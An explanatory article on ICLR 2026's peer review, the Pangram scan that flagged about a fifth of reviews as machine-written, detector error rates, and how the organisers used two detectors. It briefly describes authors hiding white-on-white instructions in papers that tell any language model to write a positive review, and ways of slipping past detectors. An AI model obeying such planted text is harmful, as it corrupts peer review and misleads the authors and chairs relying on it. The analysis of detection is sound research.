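# ICLR 2026 in Rio de Janeiro and the dispute over peer reviews written by language models

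## How ICLR reviews papers and what its 2026 rules said about language models

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is an annual academic conference on machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. It began in 2013 and, with NeurIPS and ICML, is one of the field's three leading conferences. Its subject is representation learning, which most people know as deep learning, according to the European research network ELLIS (2025). Deep learning trains large neural networks and is the technique behind ChatGPT and other language models (LLMs). The 2026 conference met in Rio de Janeiro in late April. By then its organisers had spent months on a dispute over its peer review, after an outside scan in November 2025 flagged about a fifth of the reviews as written entirely by language models.

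In computer science, a conference is usually the final place of publication, whereas in many other sciences people present work at conferences that a journal will publish later. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, explain that computer science conferences review full papers and that researchers often rate these papers as highly as journal articles or higher. They add that peer review influences careers, funding and later opportunities. The three or four reviewers of a doctoral student's ICLR paper can therefore affect that student's job prospects.

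### From submission to decision

At ICLR, reviewers read each paper and recommend accepting or rejecting it. An area chair oversees the reviews for a batch of papers and makes a recommendation on each. Senior area chairs supervise the area chairs, and a few program chairs run the whole selection process.

ICLR's 2026 author guide set deadlines of 19 September 2025 for abstracts and 24 September for papers, and limited the main text to nine pages. Reviewers then bid on the papers they wanted to review, based on the abstracts. The system automatically assigned three reviewers to each submission. According to ICLR's guide for senior area chairs, the area chair could replace up to two of them and had to add a fourth by hand.

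Reviewers had about three weeks in October to write their reviews. In ICLR's reviewer guide, the organisers told them to read the whole paper carefully, look up related work, and write a review with a fixed set of parts: a summary of the paper's claimed contributions, its strengths and weaknesses, a recommendation with one or two main reasons, the supporting arguments, and questions for the authors. During the first ten days of November, the area chairs chased late reviews, found emergency replacements, and read the submitted reviews. Every paper was supposed to have at least three good reviews by 11 November.

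Authors saw the reviews that day, and the discussion period began. Until 3 December, authors could reply and revise their papers, and reviewers could change their scores. Reviewers and area chairs then talked among themselves, sometimes in a video meeting if a paper was borderline. The area chair wrote a meta-review, a reasoned judgement based on the reviews, the authors' replies and the discussion. Senior area chairs compared these judgements across their area chairs to keep standards consistent, and took hard cases to the program chairs in early January. Authors were due to learn the outcome on 22 January 2026.

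An area chair may go against the reviewers' scores, but the organisers asked senior area chairs to discourage this unless the area chair has talked to the reviewers first, and to be ready to discuss every such case with the program chairs. The area chair has a dozen papers to judge and relies on the reviewers to read each one closely. If a review is empty or invented, someone above the reviewer has to notice.

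### Hidden names, public reviews

ICLR uses double-blind review, so authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. Area chairs cannot see the authors' names either. Unusually, ICLR posts the reviews, without the reviewers' names, on a public website, OpenReview, while the process is still running. Anyone can read them from the day the authors do. Anyone with an account can also join the discussion, though outsiders must comment under their own names.

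ICML, according to Kim and colleagues, releases reviews only for accepted papers. ICLR also keeps rejected papers and their reviews online, as well as withdrawn ones. Its reviewers stay anonymous, but authors are eventually named. According to ICLR's 2027 submission policies, every paper since the start of its open-review experiment has ended the process with its authors' names attached.

Outsiders can therefore collect and analyse all the reviews. In *Gen-Review*, Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025) did this for the eight editions from 2018 to 2025, collecting 32,652 papers and 124,615 reviews submitted by reviewers. They chose ICLR because complete reviews were available for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Someone with tens of thousands of reviews can look for patterns that an author could not see in one oddly generic review, and people did so in November 2025, with more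 than two weeks of discussion left. ICLR's organisers acknowledged that month that public reviews had let the community see problems "only visible at scale".

The same arrangement prevented authors from confronting a reviewer they suspected. They could read the review but could not learn who had written it, and their only recourse was a confidential message to the area chair or senior area chair. OpenReview's systems stored the reviewers' names, so keeping them secret depended on the site's security.

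### More papers, and not enough new reviewers

ICLR received 935 submissions in 2018, by Demetrio and colleagues' count, and 7,404 in 2024. Then came the two steepest years. These are the figures in ICLR's official fact sheet, with the percentage change worked out from them:

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 11,603 | 19,525 | +68% |
| Reviewers | 18,325 | 21,674 | +18% |
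| Area chairs | 823 | 1,634 | +99% |
| Senior area chairs | 71 | 79 | +11% |

The organisers nearly doubled the number of area chairs, so the average load for each fell from about 14 submissions to 12. For senior area chairs, the level above, it rose from roughly 163 submissions to 247. In their guide, the organisers had promised senior area chairs about 15 area chairs each, but the final numbers give an average of nearly 21. They also encouraged senior area chairs to skim all the reviews in their care, which at that ratio meant more than 900 each, and probably few managed it.

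Reviewers' workloads also grew. Demetrio and colleagues collected 46,748 reviews from the 2025 edition, about 2.6 for each reviewer on the official count. For 2026, ICLR's retrospective on the review process (ICLR, 2026) counted 76,139 reviews, or 3.5 for each of the 21,674 reviewers on the fact sheet. But the retrospective credits those reviews to only 18,054 people, an average of 4.2 each. The organisers have not explained the gap, but the fact sheet probably covers everyone on the roster, including people who never delivered a review. An experienced researcher with time to spare could manage about four reviews in three weeks, but many of the reviewers had neither the experience nor the time.

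### Reviewing as the price of submitting

The way ICLR finds its reviewers is part of the reason. People who submit papers must also review them, a rule known as reciprocal reviewing. The rule was new in 2025, and a forum user named root (2025), reporting on that year's town hall meeting, wrote that it was meant to balance the reviewing load. In 2026, anyone listed as an author on three or more submissions had to review at least six papers, and every submission needed at least one author registered to review at least three. Program chairs could reject a paper without considering its merits (a desk rejection) if none of its authors had registered. They could also desk-reject the papers of anyone with three or more submissions who didn't finish their reviews on time.

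An author needed only one accepted publication at ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML or an equivalent journal to qualify as a paper's registered reviewer, and a paper written jointly with a supervisor counted. If nobody on a submission met this requirement, the organisers waived it because they wanted newcomers to submit. The author guide sets no experience requirement for the six reviews owed by people with three or more submissions.

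Each submission gets about four reviews, but its one registered author has to write only three, so the conference still needs people who review more than required or who review without submitting a paper. Some authors who were willing to review couldn't, because the organisers froze the reviewer lists early to keep to the timetable. The organisers told authors whose invitations had expired that their papers would not be penalised.

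Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, calls the strictest form of compulsory reviewing, in which every eligible author must review, a slow-acting poison. Contrary to what such a rule assumes, many eligible authors are neither able nor willing to review well. Some contributed one specialised component to a paper and cannot judge a general submission; others know that they have no time that month but may not decline. Zhong argues that these reviewers will do the minimum that keeps their own papers from being rejected. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) calls them "conscripts" and adds that submissions have grown far faster than the number of people qualified to review them.

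Zhong suspects this but did not measure it, and ICLR's rule is milder than the one Zhong criticizes, because a team of five can send its most willing qualified member. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) makes a reasonable case for reciprocal reviewing as a potentially sustainable answer to growth, because when more papers come mainly from more authors, each wave of submissions brings its own potential reviewers. Getting those authors to finish good reviews requires careful matching by expertise and a manageable workload. In 2026, ICLR did not turn enough authors into reviewers to keep up, and submissions grew almost four times as fast as the reviewer roster.

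Late reviewers temporarily lost access to the reviews of their own papers. Area chairs warned those who submitted poor reviews, such as placeholders, and reviewers who ignored the warning risked a desk rejection. These penalties work against missing or two-line reviews. They do much less against reviewers who barely read the paper and submit a long, tidy review that a language model wrote in seconds.

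### The rules of August 2025

On 26 August 2025, a little over three weeks before the abstract deadline, the program chairs published ICLR's policies on language models in a blog post. Anyone who used a language model had to disclose it, and authors and reviewers remained responsible for whatever they submitted, however they had produced it.

The chairs presented both rules as applications of ICLR's Code of Ethics, which was last reviewed in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. The first rule rests on a clause requiring researchers to acknowledge all contributions to the research, and the second on a clause forbidding false or misleading claims. Relying on the Code gave the chairs an existing penalty, because ICLR reserves the right to reject any work that violates it. But the Code forbids *deliberately* false claims, and a reviewer who pastes in a model's invented criticism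 without checking it has been careless rather than deliberately dishonest. The second rule covers this case by making the person responsible for the output regardless of intent. The penalty also applies to submissions, so it doesn't affect a reviewer who has not submitted anything.

Most of the post consists of worked examples. Authors could use a model to fix their grammar, draft whole sections, suggest ideas, write code or analyse results. They had to disclose this and were responsible for any falsehood or plagiarism that resulted. Even if a model had produced an entire piece of research, the chairs required a human author who could be held accountable.

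A reviewer who had formed a judgement could use a language model to make the wording of a review clearer, provided the reviewer disclosed this in a field on the review form. The chairs identified two possible violations when a model generated a review from scratch. If the text contained falsehoods, hallucinations or misrepresentations, the reviewer would bear the consequences. The Code also requires reviewers to protect unpublished papers, so giving a submission to a model in a way that broke confidentiality would be a separate violation and could lead to the desk rejection of all the reviewer's own papers. The same rules applied to area chairs and their meta-reviews.

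Both violations are conditional. The chairs did not explicitly forbid generating a review or specify which tools would breach confidentiality. ICML's organisers, in the policy that Kim and colleagues reproduce, at least tried to define an acceptable service as one that does not train on users' data and limits how long it keeps them. Read literally, ICLR's August rules permitted a review written wholly by a model if the reviewer disclosed it, the content was accurate and the paper stayed confidential. The reviewer guide seems narrower, since it allows language models as a "general-purpose writing assistance tool" and tells reviewers to read the paper, but it contains no outright ban.

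Other conferences were stricter. Kim and colleagues surveyed the policies of computer science venues and found that some prohibited reviewers from using language models at all, including ICML in 2025 and the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Many more allowed reviewers to use them only for help with wording. Kim and colleagues placed ICLR 2026 in a small group that did not explicitly prohibit particular uses and relied on disclosure and accountability instead.

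The last case concerned instructions hidden in papers. Some authors had begun to add text that human readers would not see, for example in white on a white background, telling any language model given the file to write a positive review. The chairs classed this as collusion because the author had asked for a favourable review and received one. They would also hold the reviewer accountable, even one who knew nothing of the request, because reviewers are responsible for the model's output. If the hidden instruction had no effect, the author was still guilty of attempted collusion.

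The conference's documents differed somewhat on when authors had to disclose their use of language models. The August post required disclosure of any use, while the author guide asked authors to describe a model's role only if it was significant enough for the model to count as a contributor. It was therefore unclear whether an author who had used a model only to correct some grammar had to disclose it. The post clearly required reviewers to disclose their use, but gave no method for finding those who didn't. That job fell to the area chairs, who were to report problems upwards. The guide for senior area chairs says these reports might concern very late reviews, low-quality reviews, and papers with significant undisclosed use of language models, but it doesn't mention undisclosed use in reviews.

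## The complaints of November 2025 and the scan that put a number on them

ICLR released its reviews on 11 November 2025, and within a week authors were posting the strangest ones online. One author complained on Reddit about a reviewer who had listed 40 weaknesses and asked 40 questions; a careful human reviewer might list a handful of each. The author said the reviewer wanted the experiments repeated on four generations of Nvidia chips and questioned the copyright licences of standard datasets. When the authors objected, the reviewer replied with some lines about a scholar's need for inner calm.

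A blog post written soon afterwards, *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, collects more cases. One reviewer pasted in a model's answer, including the chatbot's opening words to its user. Another objected to "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because the model could not read the figures and treated them as blank. A third insisted that key information was missing when it was in the paper, and the authors eventually withdrew their submission.

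Only the pasted preamble comes close to proving that a language model wrote a review. Tired human reviewers also overlook things on the page, and some have always asked for impossible experiments. The anecdotes also couldn't show how common the practice was, since a few dozen absurd reviews among some 76,000 would not be surprising in any year.

Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had submitted a paper and suspected that a language model had written some of its reviews. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), which summarises a report by Miryam Naddaf in *Nature*, Neubig asked for help on social media. His post on X offered a bounty to anyone who would analyse the ICLR submissions. Pangram, a company that sells AI-text detection, accepted.

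### From OpenReview to five labels

Bradley Emi of Pangram published the results on 18 November. Emi (2025) explains in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that the company downloaded the reviews through OpenReview's programming interface and ran each one through a new detector called EditLens. Plagiarism Today gives the number of reviews as 75,800. Pangram also scanned the submitted papers with a different model. As a control, it ran EditLens on the reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT. It then put all the results on a public website.

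Most earlier detectors classified text as either human or AI. EditLens estimates how much a model has changed a text, and Pangram divides that estimate into five levels: fully human-written, lightly AI-edited, moderately AI-edited, heavily AI-edited and fully AI-generated. Emi does not give the cut-offs between the levels, but *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's training, which largely determines what "fully AI-generated" means. Three of the paper's four authors worked at Pangram.

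They started with customer reviews, short stories, educational web pages and news articles that people had written before ChatGPT was released. They had a commercial language model write a counterpart to each text from scratch. They also had models edit the originals, using a set of 303 instructions that ranged from fixing the grammar to rewriting everything in different words.

They then measured how far each edit had moved the text. An embedding model turned the original and the edited version into two lists of numbers that represent their content. The distance *d* between the two was one minus their cosine similarity, which makes it 0 for identical texts. Thai and colleagues treated distances up to 0.03 as human writing, because such edits were too slight to matter, and distances of 0.15 or more as fully AI-generated. In the simplest version of the method, the score rises in a straight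 line between those limits:

score = (*d* − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

An edit that moves a text by 0.09 therefore scores 0.5. Finally, they trained a language model to predict the score from the edited text alone, because people who run a detector usually don't have the original draft.

Under this scheme, a text can count as fully AI-generated even if a person wrote the first draft. Thai and colleagues intended this, because they argue that a model sometimes rewrites a document so thoroughly that the result becomes the model's work. They chose a limit of 0.15 because it best separated the most heavily edited texts from those that models had written from scratch, but the two groups overlap, so any limit misclassifies some texts. When they had a model edit the same text five times in a row, the average score rose with every pass.

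The best version of EditLens correctly sorted 90.2% of Thai and colleagues' own test texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated. When it only had to separate AI-generated texts from the rest, it was right 96.4% of the time. It did somewhat worse on emails, which were not in its training data. The training data that Thai and colleagues describe also include no academic peer reviews, although Pangram may have used other material for its commercial version.

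### A fifth of the reviews

EditLens labelled 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. More than half of all the reviews showed some AI involvement, including light editing.

The reviews with more AI text were longer, and Emi considers much of the extra length filler. Emi says typical signs are bold headings of two or three words followed by a colon, and requests for experiments very similar to those already in the paper.

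They also gave higher scores, though not necessarily because reviewers had handed over their judgement as well as the wording. Emi takes the scores as evidence that they had, because a reviewer who uses a model only to phrase an existing opinion should score papers no differently from anyone else. But reviewers decided for themselves whether to use a model, and those who did may have been less experienced, more hurried, or more generous to begin with. Emi's averages also don't compare reviews of the same paper, so differences between the papers could play a part.

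An experiment offers better support for Emi's reading. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) had language models review papers from past conferences and told them which overall recommendation to give, matching a human reviewer's. The models still gave higher marks than the humans for soundness, presentation and contribution, and reported more confidence in their reviews. Individual reviews can differ greatly from these averages, however. The blog post collecting the complaints mentions a promising paper whose authors withdrew it after two very negative reviews that Pangram had labelled entirely AI-generated. It also notes that earlier community analyses had found AI-generated reviews harsher than human ones.

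Reviewers had been using language models for some time before this. Yu and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by Liang and colleagues and by Latona and colleagues, that had found a growing amount of AI text in conference reviews. Liang and colleagues estimated the amount across whole collections of reviews, without classifying individual ones. Pangram labeled every review, which made its number much easier to understand and also let people dispute individual labels.

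### Could people have written the flagged reviews?

Pangram sells AI detection, and Emi ends the post by calling on conferences and publishers to adopt it. Because the company has a commercial interest in the result, the 21% needs checking against EditLens's error rates, starting with how often it labels human-written reviews as machine-written.

Emi gives EditLens's error rate on fully human text as 1 in 10,000. At that rate, EditLens would have wrongly flagged about 8 of the 75,800 reviews if people had written them all without help. If the real rate were a hundred times higher, at 1 in 100, there would be at most 758 false positives, which is still under 5% of the flagged reviews. For the true share to be 10% rather than 21%, EditLens would need to have mislabeled about one in eight of the other 90% of reviews.

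The control run suggests a very low false positive rate. Among the reviews from 2022, EditLens wrongly labelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited and none as fully AI-generated. This is a good test of the detector on unaided human writing, because the reviews came from the same conference and covered the same kind of research. Emi does not say how many there were, but an error rate of 1 in 10,000 implies at least roughly 10,000 reviews. If none of 10,000 reviews was wrongly labelled as fully AI-generated, the true error rate for that label could still be up to about 3 in 10,000, or some 23 false positives in the 2026 scan.

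People's own writing may have changed since 2022, and old reviews can't show whether it has. The Week's *Pangram*, a round-up of press commentary from October 2026, quotes a writer for *Slate* who uses AI and worries about having "started to internalize" how a chatbot thinks. Researchers who work with chatbots all day may well have picked up some of their phrasing. But it would take an enormous change in style to account for 15,899 reviews.

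Outsiders have also tested Pangram's detectors, with similar results on human text. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief from the University of Chicago, summarises an audit by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas. They ran four detectors on 1,992 passages in six genres, including news, novels and résumés, and on AI versions from four leading models. Pangram made almost no errors in either direction on medium-length and long passages, and slightly more on short ones. An open-source detector in the same audit misclassified between 30% and 78% of the human texts, so one detector's results are very weak evidence of another's accuracy.

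Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions available in June 2026. Pangram flagged none of 495 human passages, 165 of which were scientific writing from before 2022. This result cannot confirm a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, because a detector that wrongly flags 1 in 200 human passages could also flag none of the 495. But it makes a rate of several per cent very unlikely, and only a rate well above that could overturn the ICLR figure. Pangram also cleared all ten articles in a smaller test by the Authors Guild, described in The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*.

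In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer reports that Pangram labelled a section of about 300 words from one of his essays as 100% AI, with high confidence. DeBoer, who denies using AI for any published writing, then submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, and Pangram labelled it 100% human, also with high confidence. It also labelled smaller pieces of the disputed section as human. This was one writer deliberately looking for contradictions, on a later version of the software, so the result can't yield an error rate. But it shows that the verdict on a short passage can depend on where someone cuts the text, which matters here because many peer reviews are only a few hundred words long.

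### Human drafts that a model rewrote

A larger problem with the control is that it tests EditLens only on unaided human writing. Reviewers in 2022 had no ChatGPT to polish their drafts, so their reviews can't show how EditLens classifies a human review that a model has heavily edited. This matters because ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to use a language model to make their wording clearer. If EditLens often labels such reviews as fully AI-generated, the 21% includes reviews by people who read the paper and reached their own verdict.

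Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, tested this on a small public version of EditLens. They took 1,000 human texts from Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit and arXiv abstracts, and had three language models edit them according to 31 instructions. Setting some texts aside for training left 273,420 edited versions. They used two cut-offs to divide the EditLens scores into human, edited and AI-generated. Every text in the table below began as a human draft, and the last column shows how often EditLens classed these texts as AI-generated.

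| Type or extent of editing | Human | Edited | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edited texts | 5.2% | 67.8% | 27.0% |
| Up to 20% of words changed | 58.0% | 42.0% | 0.1% |
| 20–40% changed | 14.4% | 82.8% | 2.8% |
| 40–60% changed | 4.8% | 77.7% | 17.5% |
| 60–80% changed | 1.4% | 59.9% | 38.6% |
| 80–100% changed | 3.0% | 50.0% | 47.0% |
| Grammar instructions only | 41.7% | 57.3% | 1.1% |
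| Clarity instructions only | 2.9% | 59.6% | 37.5% |

A reviewer who asked only for grammar corrections was unlikely to have the review classified as AI-generated. Thai and colleagues likewise found that, of nine standard edits offered by the writing assistant Grammarly, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores. But after instructions to make the text clearer, more than a third of the human drafts fell into the AI-generated group, even though ICLR's rules allowed reviewers to use language models for clearer wording.

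These percentages could change the headline figure considerably. More than half of the ICLR reviews showed some AI involvement and 21% were labeled fully AI-generated, which leaves at least 22,000 with one of the three "edited" labels. If all of those were human drafts, and reviewers edited as heavily as Shan and colleagues did, reviewers would have edited about 32,000 drafts in total. EditLens would have labeled nearly 8,800 of them fully AI-generated, out of 15,899 reviews with that label. The share that a model wrote from scratch would then fall from 21% to about 9%. If the reviewers had asked only for grammar corrections, about 400 reviews would have been mislabeled, and the share would stay close to 21%.

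The lower figure of 9% is probably too pessimistic about the detector. Shan and colleagues used a much smaller model than the best version in the *EditLens* paper, they chose the cut-offs themselves, and in more than half of their edited texts the model had changed at least 60% of the words. The result also depended on the editing model. EditLens classed 40% of the texts edited by Llama as AI-generated, but only 12% of those edited by GPT-OSS. Emi's finding on scores is also some evidence that the detector didn't wrongly class a large number of edited human drafts as AI-generated, since the reviewers who wrote them would have had no obvious reason to score papers more generously. Language models probably produced most of the wording in about a fifth of the reviews, and also did the judging in a smaller but unknown share.

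Further checks could have narrowed the range. Shan and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on 14 features of style, such as variety of vocabulary. Given one edited and one generated text, it ranked them correctly 98% of the time, against 85% for the EditLens version in the table. Since the two kinds of text differ measurably, Pangram could have run a control on human reviews that a model had edited to varying degrees, but Emi reports no such control for the ICLR scan.

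### Machine-written reviews that the scan missed

Generated reviews that the detector missed would make the 21% figure too low. According to the blog post on the complaints, some reviews that looked plainly machine-written had not been flagged. Reviewers can also disguise a generated review by revising it. When Thai and colleagues ran EditLens on AI texts that human experts had edited, the score fell in 88.9% of cases, by an average of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten minutes of rewording could therefore move a generated review from the top level into one of the edited levels.

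Epoch AI tested a more deliberate disguise by showing three leading models five passages by a particular author and asking them to write something new in the same style. Pangram had caught all 297 AI passages that came from a plain request, but it missed 10% of the imitations. It missed 25% of the scientific imitations and nearly half of those written by Google's Gemini, although that last figure rests on only 33 passages. A reviewer could do the same by giving a model a few of their own old reviews.

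*SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on a rival detector, reports that the detection rate of Pangram 4, a later version, depends strongly on the length of a scientific passage. The scan may have missed short generated reviews for the same reason.

In November 2025, few reviewers had much reason to go to such trouble. ICLR had announced no systematic scan of its reviews, and someone who leaves the chatbot's preamble in the text is not trying to hide anything. The scan probably caught most of the reviews that people had simply copied and pasted. A repeat would be less reliable now that reviewers know about the first scan. According to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, Jabarian and Imas recommend regular audits of detectors because they expect an arms race between the tools and their users.

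### Judging a single review

A few hundred errors may have little effect on an estimate for the whole conference, but any one of them could lead to a false accusation against a reviewer. Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions first decide how many false accusations they can tolerate, for example 0.5% of human texts, and then compare detectors at that level. Yu and colleagues applied a stricter limit to peer reviews. They collected human reviews from before ChatGPT, had five language models from 2024 review the same papers, and set each detector to flag about 1 in 1,000 human reviews.

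At that setting, Binoculars, the best of 18 open-source detectors, caught 17% of the reviews by OpenAI's GPT-4o, 44% of those by Claude and 62% of those by Gemini. Yu and colleagues' own method has a language model review the same paper, then measures how closely the suspect review resembles the result. It caught 60% to 64% of the reviews by each of the three models. ICLR accepted both the benchmark by Yu and colleagues and the *EditLens* paper for its 2026 conference.

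The benchmark did not include Pangram, which has performed far better than open-source tools in other tests. The Chicago and Epoch AI tests included Pangram but no peer reviews, so the best evidence on how it handles reviews is still the company's own control from 2022. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, has described the detector as essentially a black box that cannot explain in detail why it flagged a text, according to The Decoder. A reviewer who disputes a label therefore has no detailed explanation to rebut. The Authors Guild advises against basing any decision on a detector alone.

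Yu and colleagues also tested a case that ICLR's rules left unclear. They had a model condense 500 human reviews into bullet points and then write full reviews only from those points, as a busy reviewer with good notes might do. Their own method, at its strictest setting, flagged about 6% of these, compared with around 60% of the reviews that a model had written from scratch. The method could distinguish them fairly well because it compares a review's content with what a model would write about the same paper. EditLens analyzes only the finished text, so it might give a review the same label whether or not the reviewer had read the paper.

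## How the organisers checked 76,000 reviews

ICLR's program chairs responded in a blog post on 19 November 2025, the day after Pangram published its scan. They announced punitive measures against authors and reviewers who had broken the August rules, and expected to carry them out within one to two weeks. On 31 March 2026, after papers had been selected, they published a retrospective on the whole review process. They described the search for machine-written reviews much more precisely there than in November, but the only penalty they mentioned for poor reviewing was milder than the one they had announced.

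### The promise of November

The chairs planned to use detectors to flag suspicious reviews and have area chairs and senior area chairs decide which were bad. Plagiarism Today reported that the chairs would not base any decision on a detector alone. Reviewers would face consequences, including desk rejection of their own papers, if they had posted very poor reviews with false claims, misrepresentations or invented references. These were already violations under the August rules.

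The organisers also asked authors who had received such reviews to send the area chair a confidential message with evidence. Plagiarism Today doubted that authors had much reason to report a favourable review. Reporting one might lose them a good score.

Few authors complained in public. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes a search of all 159,775 comments that authors posted on ICLR 2026 submissions. The search found 58 cases in which authors alleged that a specific review was AI-generated. Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated, about 0.3% of the 15,899 that received that label. The search did not cover confidential messages, so the true number of complaints must be higher. But even with twenty private complaints for every public one, authors would have reported only about 7% of the reviews that Pangram flagged.

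The complaints were fairly accurate, though. When Pangram's results supported a complaint, the authors had often cited concrete evidence, such as invented citations, and in one case the reviewer admitted using ChatGPT. In the eight cases where the results contradicted the complaint, the authors had offered only vague suspicions. Requiring evidence was therefore a sensible way for the chairs to sort complaints, but they needed another way to find the thousands of reviews that nobody had complained about.

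### Two detectors and an email

The chairs decided that people alone could not consistently find the bad reviews among more than 75,000. They ran two AI-text detectors on every review and emailed the area chairs a list of the reviews on their papers that both detectors had labelled as entirely AI-generated.

The chairs asked area chairs to treat the double flag as one aspect of quality when deciding which reviews to report as poor. They compared this to the usual practice of alerting area chairs to extremely short reviews. An area chair could therefore read a flagged review, find it reasonable and do nothing. If the area chair did report it, the senior area chair had to agree before passing the case to the program chairs, according to ICLR's guide for senior area chairs. The program chairs then had to act before the flag could lead to a penalty.

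The extra work for area chairs depended on how many reviews the detectors flagged. Each area chair was responsible for about 47 reviews on average. If the two detectors had jointly flagged as many reviews as Pangram did, each area chair's list would have contained about ten flagged reviews on average.

The retrospective does not give a date for the emails, so it is hard to know how much area chairs could do with them. On 27 November, after someone leaked reviewers' names, ICLR froze the review forms, and the next day it assigned every paper a new area chair. If the emails went out before then, many recipients had only a few days to act before they lost responsibility for the papers. If they went out afterwards, the new area chairs could no longer follow the process in ICLR's reviewer guide, which was to warn reviewers and have them correct the forms. The organisers also restored the reviews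 to their original state, which erased any corrections made since 11 November.

### How often two detectors make the same mistake

Requiring two detectors to agree protects human reviewers from false accusations, but it also lets more machine-written reviews through. The size of both effects depends on each detector's error rate and on whether the two tend to fail on the same texts. ICLR's posts do not include this information, so the following numbers are only an illustration.

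Suppose that each detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written reviews. If people had written all 76,000 reviews, a single detector would wrongly flag 760 of them. If the two detectors make errors independently, the chance that both flag the same human-written review is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, so both would flag about 8 reviews. If they always make errors on the same reviews, both would flag the same 760.

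If two detectors each caught 90% of AI-generated reviews and their errors were independent, both would catch 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9). The other 19% would go unflagged because at least one detector missed them. If the two always missed the same reviews, both would catch 90%.

Real pairs of detectors usually fall somewhere in between. If *e* is the error rate of each detector and *r* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, then the share of texts that both get wrong is:

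both wrong = *e*² + *r* × *e* × (1 − *e*)

For AI-generated reviews, an error is a miss, and the share that both detectors catch is 1 − 2*e* plus the share that both miss. With the error rates above, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Human-written reviews flagged by both, out of 76,000 | AI-generated reviews caught by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 83 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 384 | 85.5% |
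| 1 | 760 | 90% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between the two detectors' errors on human-written reviews increases false accusations tenfold, while the share of AI-generated reviews caught hardly changes. A second detector is therefore more useful if it misclassifies different human texts from the first.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found such a pair when they tested whether an open version of Pangram's detector and the open-source detector Binoculars made independent errors. The Pangram model learned from labelled examples of human and AI text, whereas Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. Out of 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, both programs wrongly flagged the same 5,278 pages, compared with the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. For human-written text, this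 pair was about as good as the first row of the table.

Their failures to detect AI text overlapped, with a correlation of 0.27 on one set of test texts and 0.18 on another. The correlation was higher between Pangram's open model and its commercial detector, at 0.43 and 0.56. Visokay and colleagues decided not to count those two as independent evidence, because they come from the same developer and may share training data or methods. ICLR's posts do not name the two detectors it used, so outsiders can't tell whether those are equally similar.

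The 1% error rate in the example may also be too optimistic. Visokay and colleagues set the open Pangram model to flag 1% of human texts in a standard test collection. When they ran it on web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones, apparently in part because it reacted to certain websites' templates. Peer reviews are a different kind of text, so the error rate for them could be higher or lower. If each of ICLR's detectors had wrongly flagged 5% of human-written reviews, then even with independent errors, both would have flagged the same 190 out of 76,000. The organisers could have measured this by running both detectors on ICLR reviews from before ChatGPT, as Pangram did with its own detector, but the retrospective mentions no such test.

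Human drafts that a language model has rewritten are a harder case. They consist largely of a model's wording, so both detectors will probably make the same mistake. In Shan and colleagues' test, the small version of EditLens wrongly flagged 27% of such drafts. Two detectors with that error rate would both flag 73 out of 1,000 drafts if their errors were independent and 270 if their errors coincided. The second detector may therefore give the least protection to reviewers who used a model only for the wording, as ICLR's rules allowed.

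A detector that examines what a review claims might help with these cases. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) presents one that splits a review into individual claims, compares them with the claims in three AI-generated reviews of the same paper, and combines the result with statistics about the wording. In the main test, it labelled as AI-generated fewer than 3.5% of the human reviews that a model had polished, but the model had strict instructions to preserve every judgement and add nothing.

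Duarte and colleagues also ran Sem-Detect and EditLens on the reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers:

| Label | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 44% | 34% |
| Human-written and refined by a model | 32% | 61% |
| AI-generated | 24% | 5% |

The number of reviews flagged depends heavily on the choice of detectors. If ICLR had paired these two, the reviews flagged by both would have been at most 5% of the total, or about 3,800, between two and three per area chair. Two detectors that both behaved like EditLens could have flagged more than 15,000. Nobody knows who wrote the reviews, so the comparison can't be used to tell which detector was right.

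Sem-Detect's estimate of 5% is probably too low. When tested on language models that were not in its training data, it caught only about two-thirds of the AI-generated reviews. If it missed the same proportion of the ICLR reviews and raised no false alarms, the true share would be about 8%. That is close to the lower estimate of 9% based on Shan and colleagues' test. Both estimates are uncertain, but either would mean that models wrote thousands of the reviews from scratch.

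### Quality or authorship

The chairs gave two reasons for not penalising reviewers simply because a model had written the text. Detectors are far from perfect, and a reviewer who had used a model for help with the writing might still have made sound judgements. But the chairs worried that many reviewers were leaving the whole job to language models and submitting poor reviews as a result. They therefore used the detectors to find reviews that needed checking and left area chairs to judge their quality.

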